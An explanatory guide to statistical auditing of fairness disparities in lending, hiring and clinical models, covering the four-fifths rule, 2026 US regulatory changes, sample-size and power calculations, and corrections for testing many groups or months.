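A difference is statistically significant if chance is unlikely to explain it, and practically significant if it is large enough to matter. In *Jones v. City of Boston* (2014), a case about testing police officers' hair for drugs, about 1.3% of Black officers' tests and just under 0.3% of white officers' tests were positive for cocaine. The difference was highly statistically significant because the city had run thousands of tests. But almost everyone passed, so the ratio of the pass rates was about 0.99, far above four-fifths.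 The appeals court held that the plaintiffs didn't also have to show practical significance. Other courts do consider it, sometimes using the four-fifths ratio to measure it.

The guideline is stricter on selective employers because a small difference between low hiring rates can produce a very unequal ratio. In an example from Raghavan and Kim, an employer that hires 2% of white and 1.5% of Black applicants fails with a ratio of 0.75, while one that hires 90% and 73% passes with a ratio of 0.81. A significance test would flag the second employer with far fewer applicants. If both groups are the same size, the 17-point gap reaches two standard deviations at about 42 people per group, while the half-point gap needs about 5,500.

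In another of their examples, a firm with 100 applicants of each sex hires 30% of the men and 20% of the women. The ratio of 0.67 fails the four-fifths guideline, but the gap is only 1.6 standard deviations, so the firm would pass the usual significance test.

Their broader objection applies to every test that compares selection rates, including a test against ε. A model that makes random predictions would pass all of them, because these tests don't measure whether the decisions were right. A developer can also set the cutoff score so that the selection rates match, even if the ranking of candidates strongly favours one group. And a model that passes with applicants in New York may fail with applicants in Atlanta.

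Raghavan and Kim still recommend using the tests to decide which practices deserve scrutiny. Selection rates don't depend on recorded outcomes, so prejudiced performance reviews can't distort them. The tests also give firms a reason to look for equally accurate models with smaller disparities. When a developer tests a model before release, Raghavan and Kim recommend adding measures of accuracy by group.

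### The law at the end of 2026

Federal agencies withdrew much of their support for disparate-impact claims in 2025 and 2026. An April 2025 executive order directed them to remove disparate impact from their guidance, regulations and enforcement.

For lenders, the main change was to Regulation B, which implements the Equal Credit Opportunity Act. According to the National Consumer Law Center, the regulation had said since 1977 that Congress intended an "effects test" for credit. On 22 April 2026, the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau published a final rule removing that statement, and the rule took effect on 21 July. The agency's summary, as given in Congress.wiki's *Equal Credit Opportunity Act (Regulation B)* (2026), describes the changes as clarifying what the Act requires. The law firm Husch Blackwell reports that the rule expressly says the Act does not recognise disparate-impact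 liability, and that most of the roughly 64,500 public comments opposed the rule.

Greenberg Traurig's *CFPB Final Rule Revises ECOA Framework, Narrows Disparate Impact and Discouragement Standards* calls it unclear whether courts will accept the agency's reading. On 29 October 2026, the National Urban League and an association of community development groups in Massachusetts sued to overturn the rule. Rouzer (2026) announced the suit in *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections* for the NCLC, which represents them. It was the second such lawsuit, according to Law360's *CFPB Faces 2nd Suit Over Bid To 'Erase' Fair Lending Rules*.

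In August 2026, the Federal Trade Commission also gave up disparate-impact cases, saying they exceed its authority (Law360, *FTC Abandons Disparate Impact For Discrimination Cases*). Some states have moved the other way. New Jersey, for example, adopted its own disparate-impact rule, which the Mortgage Bankers Association asked a federal court to strike down (Romero, 2026, *Mortgage Bankers Association sues to block New Jersey's new disparate-impact rule*).

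In employment, the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel concluded on 9 June 2026 that the guidelines containing the four-fifths rule are unconstitutional. Other agencies then dropped them:

- The Office of Personnel Management, which sets rules for federal hiring, removed its references to the guidelines in July. OPM cited the Justice Department's opinion.
- The Department of Labor's *Rescission of Executive Order 11246 Implementing Regulations* took effect on 26 October. It ended the department's rules for federal contractors, including its copy of the guidelines, as HR Daily Advisor reports.
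- The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC) sent its own proposed rescission to the White House for review, according to Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance*.

The EEOC had planned to take final action on the rescission in November, but it still appeared to be pending in early December. Until the rescission is final, the EEOC's version of the guidelines remains in force, including the four-fifths rule. DirectEmployers (2026) reports that the record-keeping requirements were routinely renewed in June, until 30 June 2029.

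Rescinding the guidelines would not abolish disparate-impact claims in employment, because the Civil Rights Act itself allows them. Private plaintiffs and civil rights groups have brought most of the important cases and can continue to do so. The invented lender's position is less certain. The CFPB reads the credit statute as making a gap in approval rates unlawful only if the lender intended to discriminate, however large or statistically significant the gap is. State law or the lender's own policy may still require it to act.

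### Who should bear the cost of uncertainty?

In a borderline case, a mistake would harm the protected group under a violation test and the lender under a compliance test.

Part of the case for protecting the deployer is the pressure that a strict test creates. The Office of Legal Counsel objected that the EEOC's guidelines "pressure employers to engage in race-based decision-making" (quoted in Knappenberger, 2026, *DOJ concludes employment disparate impact rules unconstitutional*). The mortgage bankers make a similar argument against New Jersey's rule.

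The arithmetic supports this concern when samples are small. With 2,000 applicants, the lender passes the compliance test only if the measured gap is at most 0.010. For a 95% chance of passing, the lender needs a model with a true gap of about −0.03, which means it approves protected applicants at a rate about three percentage points higher than reference applicants. With 8,000 applicants, the lender would have the same chance with a true gap of 0.01 in the reference group's favour. The pressure to favour the protected group therefore comes from combining a strict test with too little data.

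The argument for the affected group starts from the fact that its members can do little about the uncertainty. Burrows (2026), a former chair of the EEOC, writes in *A Labor Day Prescription for Preserving Fair Employment in the Digital Age* that automated systems can reject qualified people for reasons that even the employer can't explain. An applicant sees only one decision, while the deployer has the records and decides how much data to collect.

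A test that requires proof of a disparity also gives the deployer a reason to collect less data. Raghavan and Kim warn that firms may prefer small datasets because they are less likely to produce significant results. If the lender's true gap were 0.07, a two-sided 5% test against zero would fail to detect it about 18% of the time with 2,000 applicants and 70% of the time with 500. The compliance test reverses the incentive, since more data makes it easier for an acceptable model to pass. But this argument is weaker for a small lender that has already used every application it received.

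It helps to state how much worse one mistake is than the other. Let F be the cost of a false flag, M the cost of a missed violation and P the probability that the true disparity exceeds the limit. Flagging the model has an expected cost of (1 − P) × F, and leaving it alone has an expected cost of P × M. Flagging is therefore cheaper when

P > F / (F + M)

Requiring 95% confidence in a violation makes sense on this basis if a false flag is 19 times as bad as a missed violation. The compliance test makes sense if a missed violation is 19 times as bad as a false flag, and the hard threshold makes sense if the two mistakes are equally bad. With a flat prior, the lender's P is about 80%, so the lender should flag the model unless a false flag is more than four times as bad as a missed violation. With the earlier prior, based on similar models with gaps around 0.02, P is 26%, so flagging makes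 sense only if a missed violation is nearly three times as bad as a false flag.

This calculation ignores the fact that missing a gap of 0.15 is worse than missing one of 0.051. Still, few people would defend weighting either kind of error 19 times as heavily as the other if a flag only led to a closer look at the model.

Under the traditional legal procedure, the plaintiff has to establish the disparity and the employer then has to justify the practice, so a false flag leads to a costly defence but not automatically to liability. The Justice Department's opinion would shift more of the burden to the plaintiff. An employer would only have to show that a practice is rational, convenient or helpful for a valid business purpose, as Knappenberger reports, while the plaintiff would need stronger evidence that this particular practice caused the disparity. An easier defence makes a false flag cheaper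 for the employer, which on the cost calculation is a reason to demand less statistical certainty from the plaintiff.

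## How many people are needed for a reliable decision?

The lender's result is borderline because 2,000 applicants are too few to reliably distinguish a gap of 0.07 from the limit of 0.05. If the true gap is 0.07, the violation test detects it only 21% of the time. This probability is the test's power, and auditors commonly plan for 80%. To reach 80% with its present mix of groups, the lender would need about 18,100 applicants, nine times as many as it has.

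Showing that a good model complies can take far fewer people. If the model approves both groups at exactly the same rate, the compliance test has an 80% chance of passing it with about 2,900 applicants. This takes fewer applicants because the model's true gap is 0.05 from the limit instead of 0.02.

### Deriving the sample size

Singh and colleagues give a formula for the number of people an audit needs. For the violation test at 95% confidence and 80% power, the derivation has four steps:

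1. The test declares a violation when the estimate is more than 1.645 standard errors above the limit ε. This keeps false flags to 5%.
2. The estimates scatter around the true disparity D, and 80% of them lie above a point 0.84 standard errors below D.
3. The test therefore has 80% power when that point coincides with the cut-off in step 1. D is then 1.645 + 0.84 = 2.49 standard errors above ε.
4. The standard error shrinks with the square root of the number of people, n. Setting D − ε equal to 2.49 standard errors and solving for n gives the sample size.

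In general form, the result is

n = (z₁ + z₂)² × (σ_r²/w_r + σ_p²/w_p) / (D − ε)²

Here z₁ is the multiple for the error rate (1.645) and z₂ is the multiple for the power (0.84). The groups' shares of the sample are w_r and w_p. Each σ² is the variance one person contributes. For approvals, this is the approval rate times (1 − the approval rate).

For the lender, the middle term is 0.25/0.70 + 0.2451/0.30 = 1.174, so n is 6.18 × 1.174 / 0.02², or about 18,100 applicants. With 7,900 applicants, the violation test would detect the gap half the time. The lender would need 25,100 applicants for 90% power and 31,800 for 95%.

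The same formula works for the compliance test, with ε − D as the distance. It also works for other disparity measures if the variances and the distance are measured on the same scale. For example, on the logarithmic scale, if the lender's true ratio of approval rates is 0.86, it would take about 6,900 applicants to show that the ratio is above four-fifths.

Singh and colleagues use 1.96 for z₁ instead of 1.645, although their test is one-sided. Their derivation requires a false-flag rate of at most 5%, and 1.96 gives a rate of 2.5%. The larger multiple raises every sample size by about 27%, so the lender's 18,100 would become 23,000. An auditor who collects the larger sample but tests with 1.645 gets 88% power instead of 80%.

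### The census-income example

Singh and colleagues apply their formula to a model that predicts from US census survey data whether a person earns more than $50,000. They compare white people with Black people and set the limit at zero, so the audit only has to show that some disparity exists. For the assumed disparity, they use the one they measured in their test data.

| Measure | Assumed disparity | People needed |
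|---|---|---|
| Selection rate | 0.09 | 855 |
| True positive rate | 0.11 | 1,379 |
| Precision | 0.06 | 4,364 |
| True negative rate | 0.03 | 6,540 |
| Negative predictive value | 0.003 | 846,671 |

Negative predictive value is the share of people the model classes as low earners who really are. The figure of 846,671 is so large because the disparity is tiny and the formula divides by its square. (The variance formula printed for this measure contains the true negative rate where the negative predictive value belongs, a slip like the one in the formula for precision. The last figure and the one for precision may therefore be somewhat off, but the tiny disparity would dominate the last one in any case.)

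A limit above zero changes these numbers greatly. The unrounded disparity in selection rates is 0.093, only 0.043 above a limit of 0.05, so the required sample rises from 855 to about 4,000, or about 3,150 with the one-sided multiple. The effect is the opposite for negative predictive value. Its disparity of 0.003 is well within the limit, so there is no violation to detect, and a few thousand people would be enough to show compliance.

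The published figures also assume that the auditor can choose how many people to sample from each group. About half of the 855 would have to be Black, but Black people make up only 7% of the data. An auditor who sampled at random from the whole population would need about 3,400 people with a limit of zero, and about 15,700 with a limit of 0.05.

### Distance from the limit and the size of the smaller group

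The next table shows how many people either test needs for 80% power, using the lender's variances. The distance is the difference between the true gap and the limit.

| Distance from the limit | Smaller group 50% | 30% | 10% | 5% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 600 | 700 | 1,700 | 3,200 |
| 0.05 | 2,400 | 2,900 | 6,700 | 12,800 |
| 0.03 | 6,800 | 8,100 | 18,700 | 35,500 |
| 0.02 | 15,300 | 18,100 | 42,200 | 79,800 |
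| 0.01 | 61,200 | 72,600 | 169,000 | 319,000 |

Halving the distance between the disparity and the limit quadruples the number of people needed, so some cases remain uncertain even with large datasets. Zhang and Chu had test sets of about 20,000 to 76,000 records, yet the 95% interval contained the limit of 0.05 in 17 of 60 pass-or-fail verdicts.

The size of the smaller group matters more than the total number of applicants. At a distance of 0.02, the lender would need at least 3,800 protected applicants even if it had an unlimited number of reference applicants. If the protected group makes up 5% of applicants, the lender would have to process tens of thousands of applications to reach that number.

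More applicants are also needed when approval rates are near one half, because the variance is greatest there. *Samples in randomized clinical trials with interim analysis*, a guide for medical researchers, notes the same effect in trials that compare two proportions. If the lender approved 90% of reference applicants and 83% of protected applicants, the gap would still be 0.07, but about 9,300 applicants would be enough instead of 18,100.

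### Which true gap to plan for

The formula requires a value for the true gap, which is what the audit is meant to measure. Using the estimate from a first sample, as in the census example, is risky when that estimate is imprecise. The lender's 95% interval runs from 0.023 to 0.117. If the true gap is 0.06 instead of 0.07, the lender needs a sample of 72,600, but if it is 0.10, the lender needs only 2,900.

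A better starting point is the smallest violation the lender would regret missing. If it decides that a gap of 0.08 is too serious to miss, it needs about 8,100 applicants and accepts that it will often miss smaller violations. Choosing this gap is a policy decision, like choosing the limit itself.

The compliance test usually assumes that the true gap is zero, a convention from non-inferiority trials in medicine, which try to show that a new treatment is not worse than an existing one by more than a set margin. According to *Through the looking glass*, an introduction to these trials, researchers usually calculate the sample size as if the two treatments were equally good, and the number falls considerably if the new treatment is a little better. The lender's figure of 2,900 also assumes no gap, which is optimistic for a credit model because approval rates are rarely exactly equal. A model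 with a true gap of 0.02 also complies with the policy, but showing this takes about 8,200 applicants, or 18,400 if the true gap is 0.03.

*Bayesian sample size calculations for external validation studies of risk prediction models* (2025) describes a way to account for this uncertainty when planning a study. The researcher specifies a range of plausible values instead of a single one, then chooses a sample size that meets the study's aim with a stated probability, called the assurance. The method is for medical prediction models, and researchers can apply it separately to minority subgroups.

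Suppose the lender believes the true gap is about 0.07, with a standard deviation of 0.01. With 18,100 applicants, the power is 98% if the gap is 0.08 but only 34% if it is 0.06. Averaged over the lender's uncertainty about the gap, the chance of declaring a violation is about 70%, not the planned 80%. Raising that chance to 80% would take about 31,000 applicants.

A small pilot study can supply rough approval rates for estimating the variances, which affect the required sample size less than the distance between the true disparity and the threshold does. A lender that keeps adding data after looking at the test result needs to correct for repeated testing, because each test is another chance to flag a disparity falsely.

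### How to divide the sample between groups

An auditor who can choose whom to sample should start with the group where one more person most reduces the variance of the gap. In the lender's file, the protected group is smaller, so adding one applicant to it reduces the variance about five times as much as adding one to the reference group. This advantage shrinks as the protected group grows, and the best split is the one where adding a person to either group would reduce the variance equally.

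*From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy* (2026), on human auditing of AI output, derives the general rule. The aim is to minimise the sum of aⱼ/nⱼ over the groups, where nⱼ is the number of people in group j and the total is fixed at B. Adding a Lagrange multiplier λ for the fixed total and setting the derivative to zero gives aⱼ/nⱼ² = λ for every group, and therefore

nⱼ = B × √aⱼ / Σ√aₖ

For a gap between two groups, aⱼ is the group's variance σⱼ², so each group's share of the sample should be proportional to its standard deviation. Statisticians call this Neyman allocation. The sample size then simplifies to

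n = ( (z₁ + z₂) × (σ_r + σ_p) / (D − ε) )²

The lender's standard deviations are 0.500 and 0.495, so the total is smallest when the sample is split almost evenly between the two groups. This lowers the total from 18,100 to 15,300 but raises the number of protected applicants from about 5,400 to 7,600. If protected applicants are hard to find, this split may not be the easiest to achieve. The reduction is much larger when the protected group is small. If it makes up 5% of applicants, an even split lowers the total from 79,800 to 15,300.

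Survey statisticians often use a different version of the rule, in which aⱼ also includes the square of the group's share of the population. That version gives the most precise estimate of the overall average, not of the gap. Under it, the lender would sample about 70% reference applicants and 30% protected applicants, the same mix the lender has now.

In practice, the standard deviations are unknown before the audit. *Fairness Auditing with Multi-Agent Collaboration* (2024) therefore calls Neyman allocation impractical and uses it as a baseline for judging other methods. When both approval rates are in the middle of the range, an even split is close to the best one because the standard deviation changes little there. It is 0.50 at a rate of 0.5 and 0.46 at a rate of 0.3. The choice of split matters when one rate is extreme. If the two groups' approval rates are 0.02 and 0.50, the first group's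 standard deviation is only 0.14, and that group should make up about 22% of the sample.

The lender can't decide who applies for a loan, but it can add older applications from the protected group if the model would score them the same way. It has more control over the sample when an audit requires a lot of work on each case, such as a manual review, because it can choose which files to review.

### Measures that depend on a rare outcome

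Some disparity measures need larger samples because they use only some of the applicants. With the invented repayment data for the lender, detecting a gap 0.02 above the limit would take about 18,100 applicants for approval rates, 26,700 for true positive rates, and 41,900 for false positive rates. False positive rates need the most because they use only the applicants who would default, who are fewer than those who would repay.

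The loss is more severe when the outcome is rare. In one task, Zhang and Chu predicted which hospital patients would be readmitted within 30 days. The test set had almost 20,000 hospital stays, but two of the racial groups had only 43 and 31 readmissions from which to calculate a true positive rate. If the model flagged about a quarter of the readmissions in each group, a test of whether the gap between these two groups exceeds a limit of 0.05 would have 80% power only if the true gap were about 0.30 or more.

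Repeated records from the same patient reduce the information further. In the same data, 9,206 of the 19,938 stays belonged to patients with more than one stay. When Zhang and Chu resampled patients instead of stays, the intervals became up to 1.7 times as wide. An auditor would need almost three times as many records to compensate for a 1.7-fold widening.

A planner can allow for this with a design effect, the factor by which related records increase the required sample size. If each person contributes m records with a correlation of ρ between them, the design effect is about 1 + (m − 1) × ρ. Alseelawi and Aljumaily (2026), in *Qistas*, use this adjustment to plan a fairness test of language models in Iraq. Each of their test items is a pair of requests that differ only in the social group mentioned. Two pairs written from the same template, with a correlation of 0.3 between them, give a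 design effect of 1.3. If the lender's applicants had each applied twice with the same correlation, the lender would need about 23,600 applications instead of 18,100.

Alseelawi and Aljumaily also changed their plan because of a rare outcome. One of their tests checks whether a model refuses requests about one group more often than the same requests about another. Only pairs in which the model answers one request and refuses the other can show a difference. With 30 pairs, of which they expected nine to be informative, the test would have 80% power only if the model refused the request about the same group in about 91% of the informative pairs. They raised the number of pairs to 50, which lowers the required share to 84%. They say the test can still detect only strong asymmetries.

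When an audit has enough people but too few known outcomes, the people with unknown outcomes can help. Gao and Gronsbell (2025), in *Reliable fairness auditing with semi-supervised inference*, use a small set of patients whose true diagnosis is known to learn how the diagnosis relates to the model's score and other recorded information, separately in each group. They then predict the diagnosis for a much larger set of patients and calculate the disparity from the predictions. In audits of health records and medical images, this reduced the variance of the estimates by about half, as doubling the number of known diagnoses would.

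The method assumes that the patients with known diagnoses were selected at random. The lender's data violate this assumption because the lender observes repayment only for the applicants it approved.

### The smallest detectable disparity

Often the amount of data is fixed, and the useful calculation runs the other way. The smallest disparity that the violation test detects with 80% power is

ε + 2.49 × SE

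For the lender, this is 0.05 + 2.49 × 0.024, or 0.11. For the compliance test, the largest gap with an 80% chance of passing is ε − 2.49 × SE, or −0.01, which is a slight advantage for the protected group. If the true gap is between −0.01 and 0.11, 2,000 applicants are too few for a reliable decision.

| Applicants | Largest true gap with an 80% chance of passing | Smallest true gap with an 80% chance of being declared a violation |
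|---|---|---|
| 500 | −0.07 | 0.17 |
| 2,000 | −0.01 | 0.11 |
| 8,000 | 0.02 | 0.08 |
| 32,000 | 0.035 | 0.065 |

The lender can calculate these values before looking at approval decisions by group, using only the group sizes and a rough approval rate. Alseelawi and Aljumaily publish such values before testing any model. They also require every finding of "no evidence" to come with the smallest effect the test could have detected.

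A power figure is informative only if it was calculated for the test that produced the verdict. In the prior-authorization audit, Selvaraj and colleagues gave a power of 51% for race, but this was for a test against zero, not for their tolerance rule. The interval for race extends about 4.25 points on each side of the estimate, so it fits inside the five-point tolerance only if the estimate is within 0.75 points of zero. Even if the true error rates were identical, the interval would fit only about 27% of the time. Raising that chance to 80% would take about 1,800 cases with a recorded race, about twice the 920 they had.

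### Small groups in a clinical benchmark

Roy, Girmachew and Chavan (2026), in *KAISEN*, show that even a large dataset can split into small groups. They built an audit procedure for medical risk models and tested it on 12,000 synthetic patients for each of 16 diseases. They divided the patients by 15 characteristics, such as race, income and insurance, and by three combinations of these. Of the 78 resulting groups, 54 had fewer than 500 patients in the test data. The median group size was 308, and the smallest group, uninsured Black patients, had 30.

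Their table of power by sample size is inconsistent. The disparity is the equalized-odds difference, the larger of the gaps in true and false positive rates. With 1,000 patients per group, the table lists 0.046 as the smallest detectable disparity. The power to detect a disparity of 0.05 should then be above 80%, but the same row lists it as 15%. The two columns would agree only if the power figures were based on about one-eleventh as many patients as the smallest detectable disparities. If the power figures are right, the smallest detectable disparity with 1,000 patients per group is about 0.15.

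Roy and colleagues also write that detecting a disparity of 0.05 with 80% power requires roughly 8,000 patients per group. However, their table shows only 73% power at that size, and its other entries suggest that 80% would require about 9,500. All the groups in the benchmark are much smaller than this.

A separate table is more useful because it gives the smallest detectable disparity for each characteristic, based on the number of patients with the disease in that characteristic's smallest group. These values do agree with the formula that Roy and colleagues state.

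| Characteristic | Patients with the disease in the smallest group | Smallest detectable disparity | Average measured disparity | Diseases with a significant result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Insurance | 39 | 0.29 | 0.51 | 16 of 16 |
| Race | 9 | 0.60 | 0.27 | 11 of 16 |
| Food security | 123 | 0.16 | 0.19 | 16 of 16 |
| Age | 30 | 0.33 | 0.11 | 0 of 16 |
| Sex | 149 | 0.15 | 0.03 | 0 of 16 |

The measured disparity is larger by race than by food security, but it was significant for fewer diseases because one racial group is so small. No result was significant for age, but this is weak evidence that there is no disparity, since a disparity of 0.11 is only a third of the smallest one that the data could reliably detect. Across the 15 characteristics, the number of significant results had a rank correlation of 0.56 with the measured disparity. The correlation rose to 0.78 when Roy and colleagues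 divided the disparity by its smallest detectable value.

These detectable values are probably too pessimistic. The formula treats both groups in a comparison as if they were as small as the smallest one, but the other group is often much larger. Of the 12 characteristics that Roy and colleagues class as underpowered, seven were still significant for all 16 diseases.

Combining characteristics makes the groups even smaller. For income combined with race, the smallest group contained fewer than one patient with the disease on average, and the formula gives a smallest detectable disparity of 2.98. A difference between two rates can't exceed 1, so no disparity in that group could be detected reliably. *A statistical framework for identifying subgroup vulnerability to predictive multiplicity* (2026), a study of clinical AI, had adequate power for 75% of the groups defined by one characteristic,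 31% of those defined by two and none of those defined by three.

In simulations for *Overcoming the Resolution Limit* (2026), the same true gap of 0.15 led to a finding in about 9% of runs when the group had five members and in about 95% when it had 120. The paper recommends treating a group without a finding as unresolved and reporting the smallest detectable effect alongside the raw disparity. Ferrara and colleagues calculated that some groups are too small for any finding. If there is reason to suspect harm to such a group, *Overcoming the Resolution Limit* suggests looking at other evidence, such as which features the model uses, how they relate to group membership and how the organisation has treated the group in the past.

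## What changes when many groups, measures or dates are tested?

A violation test at 95% confidence flags a model in 5% of samples when its true gap is exactly at the limit. An auditor who runs 20 such tests takes that risk 20 times. If the tests are independent and all 20 true gaps are at the limit, the chance of at least one false flag is

1 − 0.95²⁰ = 0.64

This is the worst case. If the 20 true gaps were 0.03 and each test had the lender's standard error of 0.024, the chance of at least one false flag would be about 13%. Tests on the same model are also rarely independent. Suppose the lender compares 20 groups of 600 people with the same 1,400 reference applicants. If the reference group's approval rate is high by chance, all 20 measured gaps widen, so false flags come in clusters. With all true gaps at the limit, the chance of at least one false flag is about 44%, although the average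 number is still one.

### Requiring a model to pass for every group

A lender that approves a model only if it passes the compliance test for every group does not need to correct for the number of tests. If the true gap for one group is above the limit, the model passes for that group in at most 5% of samples, and requiring it to pass for 19 other groups as well cannot make wrongful approval more likely.

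The cost falls on good models. The next table assumes independent tests, each with the lender's standard error.

| Number of groups | At least one false flag, with all true gaps at the limit | Approval of a model that breaks the policy for one group | Approval of a model that treats all groups alike |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | at most 5% | 66% |
| 5 | 23% | at most 5% | 13% |
| 10 | 40% | at most 5% | 2% |
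| 20 | 64% | at most 5% | under 0.1% |

A shared reference group would raise the 13% to about 24%, but the pattern would be the same. To approve an equal-treatment model 80% of the time with 20 groups, the lender needs each comparison to succeed 98.9% of the time. That takes about 7,300 applicants per comparison instead of 2,900. The incentive to collect more data therefore grows with the number of groups. *The Intersectionality Problem for Algorithmic Fairness* (2024) reports an experiment in which fairness metrics built on hypothesis tests also encouraged developers to gather more data.

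Adding groups has the opposite effect when a certificate of fairness is based on a test against zero. In their February 2026 paper on empirical likelihood, Tang and colleagues test all groups jointly and issue a certificate if the test does not reject zero disparity. Adding groups with no disparity makes this certificate easier to get, because the cut-off for the test statistic rises from 3.84 for one group to 31.4 for 20. The lender's gap of 2.9 standard errors contributes about 8.4 to the statistic, so the lender fails when only that group is tested. If the lender added 19 separate groups with no disparity, they would contribute about 1 each on average, and the lender would get the certificate about three times in four.

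### Bonferroni and Benjamini-Hochberg

The number of tests matters when an auditor wants to identify the groups in which a model breaks the policy, and two corrections for it are common. Suppose the lender tests six groups against the 0.05 limit and gets the p-values below. Group F is the original protected group, with its p-value of 0.20.

| Group | p-value | Below 0.05? | Below the Bonferroni cut-off of 0.0083? | Benjamini-Hochberg cut-off | Flagged by Benjamini-Hochberg? |
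|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.003 | yes | yes | 0.0083 | yes |
| B | 0.012 | yes | no | 0.0167 | yes |
| C | 0.027 | yes | no | 0.0250 | yes |
| D | 0.031 | yes | no | 0.0333 | yes |
| E | 0.045 | yes | no | 0.0417 | no |
| F | 0.200 | no | no | 0.0500 | no |

The Bonferroni correction divides the permitted error rate by the number of tests, here 0.05 / 6 = 0.0083, and flags only groups with p-values at or below that value. Each compliant group then has at most a 0.83% chance of being falsely flagged, so the chance of at least one false flag across the six tests is at most 5%, whether or not the tests are independent.

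This protection makes real violations harder to detect. With 20 groups, it raises the multiple of the standard error from 1.645 to 2.81. For a group with the lender's amount of data and a true gap of 0.10, this lowers the chance of detection from 66% to 23%.

The Benjamini-Hochberg procedure is less strict. It has three steps:

1. Sort the p-values from smallest to largest.
2. Compare the smallest with 1/6 of 0.05, the next with 2/6 of 0.05, and so on.
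3. Find the last p-value that is at or below its cut-off, and flag that group and every group above it in the list.

In the table, the last such p-value is D's, so the procedure also flags C, even though C's p-value is slightly above its own cut-off.

Benjamini-Hochberg limits the false discovery rate, which is the expected share of flags that are false, counting the share as zero when there are no flags. The 5% is an average over many audits, so we can't use it to work out how many of these four flags are wrong. If every group complies, any flag is false, and the procedure limits the chance of any flag to 5%, as Bonferroni does. If many groups break the policy, it allows a few false flags among many correct ones. Roy and colleagues used it for their 16 synthetic diseases and 15 patient characteristics. Without a correction, those 240 tests at the 5% level would produce about 12 significant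 results even if no disparity existed.

A lender could exploit both corrections by adding groups that have no disparity. If it added 11 such groups, all with large p-values, the smallest cut-off would fall to 0.05 / 17 = 0.0029. Neither method would then flag any group, not even A, although nothing about A had changed. An auditor who adjusts for the number of groups therefore needs a reason to include each one.

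### Auditing overlapping subgroups

The groups in a real audit often overlap, because women under 25 also count as women and as people under 25. Cherian and Candès developed a method for such collections. They issue a separate certificate for each group and want all of them to be correct at once, so they need a correction that the all-groups approval rule does not. They calculate it with a bootstrap:

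1. Draw a bootstrap sample from the audit data.
2. For each group, calculate how far the disparity in the new sample is from the original estimate, scaled to allow for the size of the group.
3. Record the largest of these errors.
4. Repeat many times, and use the 95th percentile of the recorded errors to set the margins for all groups.

Overlapping groups tend to have similar errors, so the largest error grows more slowly as more groups are tested than it would if the groups were separate. The Bonferroni correction doesn't account for this overlap, so it is often stricter than necessary. Without scaling, the margins for all but the largest groups were too wide to be useful.

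The guarantee holds only in large samples. In a simulation with true values close to the limit and a target of 10%, at least one certificate was false in 17% of trials with 400 observations and in 9.5% with 1,600.

Cherian and Candès flag groups using the Benjamini-Hochberg procedure, which is valid for independent tests and for some kinds of positively related tests. They prove that tests of yes-or-no outcomes meet this condition in large samples, even when groups overlap, provided the reference value is known in advance. They expect the procedure to work with an estimated reference value too, and in simulations with census data the share of false flags stayed well below the 10% target.

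Their COMPAS audit covered combinations of race, sex and age among 6,781 people, with the false discovery rate set at 10%. Besides the young defendants mentioned earlier, it flagged women, women under 25, and white women under 25 for unusually low precision. Each of these groups contains the next, so the three flags may reflect one problem. White women under 25 also had the largest shortfall in Tang and colleagues' uncorrected analysis, and the flag makes it less likely that chance alone explains that result.

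### When the screening tests meet many groups

In their October 2026 paper, Tang and colleagues combined Benjamini-Hochberg with their certification test and their more sensitive screening tests. They divided 1,000 simulated people among 26 separate groups, set the tolerance at 0.25 and aimed for a false-flag share of 5%. The table shows results when no group broke the limit. Every flag is then false, so the share equals the chance of flagging at least one group.

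| Method | All true disparities zero, normal data | All at the limit, normal data | All at the limit, skewed data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Certification test | 0% | 5% | 5% |
| One-sided t-test | 0% | 3% | 0% |
| Screening test | 23% | 27% | 37% |
| More sensitive screening test | 30% | 90% | 85% |

The certification test met the target, but each figure comes from only 100 runs, so its true rate at the limit could be between about 2% and 11%.

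The screening tests missed the target by a wide margin even when there was no disparity, probably in part because the groups were small. Each group had only about 38 people, whom the tests divide into 19 pairs. To flag a single group, Benjamini-Hochberg requires a p-value of at most 0.05 / 26, or 0.0019, and a large-sample approximation is least reliable for such extreme values. The tests are also designed to raise more alerts at the limit. Tang and colleagues present this combination as exploratory and do not claim that it controls false flags.

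The extra alerts do include additional violations. With normal data, when half the groups exceeded the limit by 0.25, the more sensitive screening test detected 58% of those groups and the certification test detected 19%. The shares of false flags were 16% for the screening test and 4% for the certification test.

### Searching for subgroups that nobody named in advance

An auditor may not know which groups to test. Five yes-or-no characteristics already define 242 subgroups if each can be yes, no or unspecified, and ten define 59,048. The largest gap found among many subgroups, on average, overstates the true gap for that subgroup. If 20 separate groups each had a true gap of 0.03 and the lender's standard error, the largest estimate would average about 0.075.

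Debelak (2026), in *FairTree*, adapts a method from educational testing to this search. It looks for groups in which a model's prediction errors are systematically higher, lower or more variable. For a characteristic such as age, the faster of its two versions works as follows:

1. Sort the people by age.
2. Add up their prediction errors one by one, each measured from the average error.
3. Find the point where this running total is furthest from zero.
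4. Compare that distance, suitably scaled, with a cut-off of 1.358, which corresponds to a 5% error rate.

The running total of errors, added in order of age, fluctuates around zero if errors are unrelated to age, but moves steadily away from zero across the affected ages if predictions for young people are too low. A single test of this total replaces separate tests at every possible age boundary. The algorithm applies a Bonferroni correction across characteristics, splits the data at the strongest significant result, and repeats the search within each part.

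Debelak simulated datasets with five characteristics and compared FairTree with an existing search tool, SliceLine. When the model treated everyone alike, the faster version of FairTree falsely reported a difference in 2% to 5% of datasets. At its default setting, SliceLine reported no differences, even when real ones existed. At a more sensitive setting, it falsely reported a difference in 94% of datasets with 100 people and 26% of datasets with 500.

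FairTree was still less likely to detect disparities in small groups. In a sample of 500, it detected the same disparity 91% of the time when the affected group had 100 members but only 32% of the time when it had 50. It can also attribute a disparity to the wrong characteristic. In one simulation of essay grading, the model penalised essays on one topic, and boys and girls tended to choose different topics. FairTree found a problem in every dataset but identified the topic as the only source in just 66% of them.

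FairTree tests whether errors differ at all, not whether they differ by more than a tolerance. A group it finds may therefore be within the tolerance, and checking this requires a separate test on fresh data. Cherian and Candès recommend splitting the data before the search, using one part to find a manageable list of groups and the other to test them.

### Testing every month

Repeated audits create the same problem over time. If the lender tests 12 separate months of applications and the true gap is always exactly 0.05, the chance of at least one false flag is 46%. If it instead tests all the data collected so far each month, the chance is about 18% because the 12 results are closely related, but the lender would eventually flag the model if it kept testing this way indefinitely.

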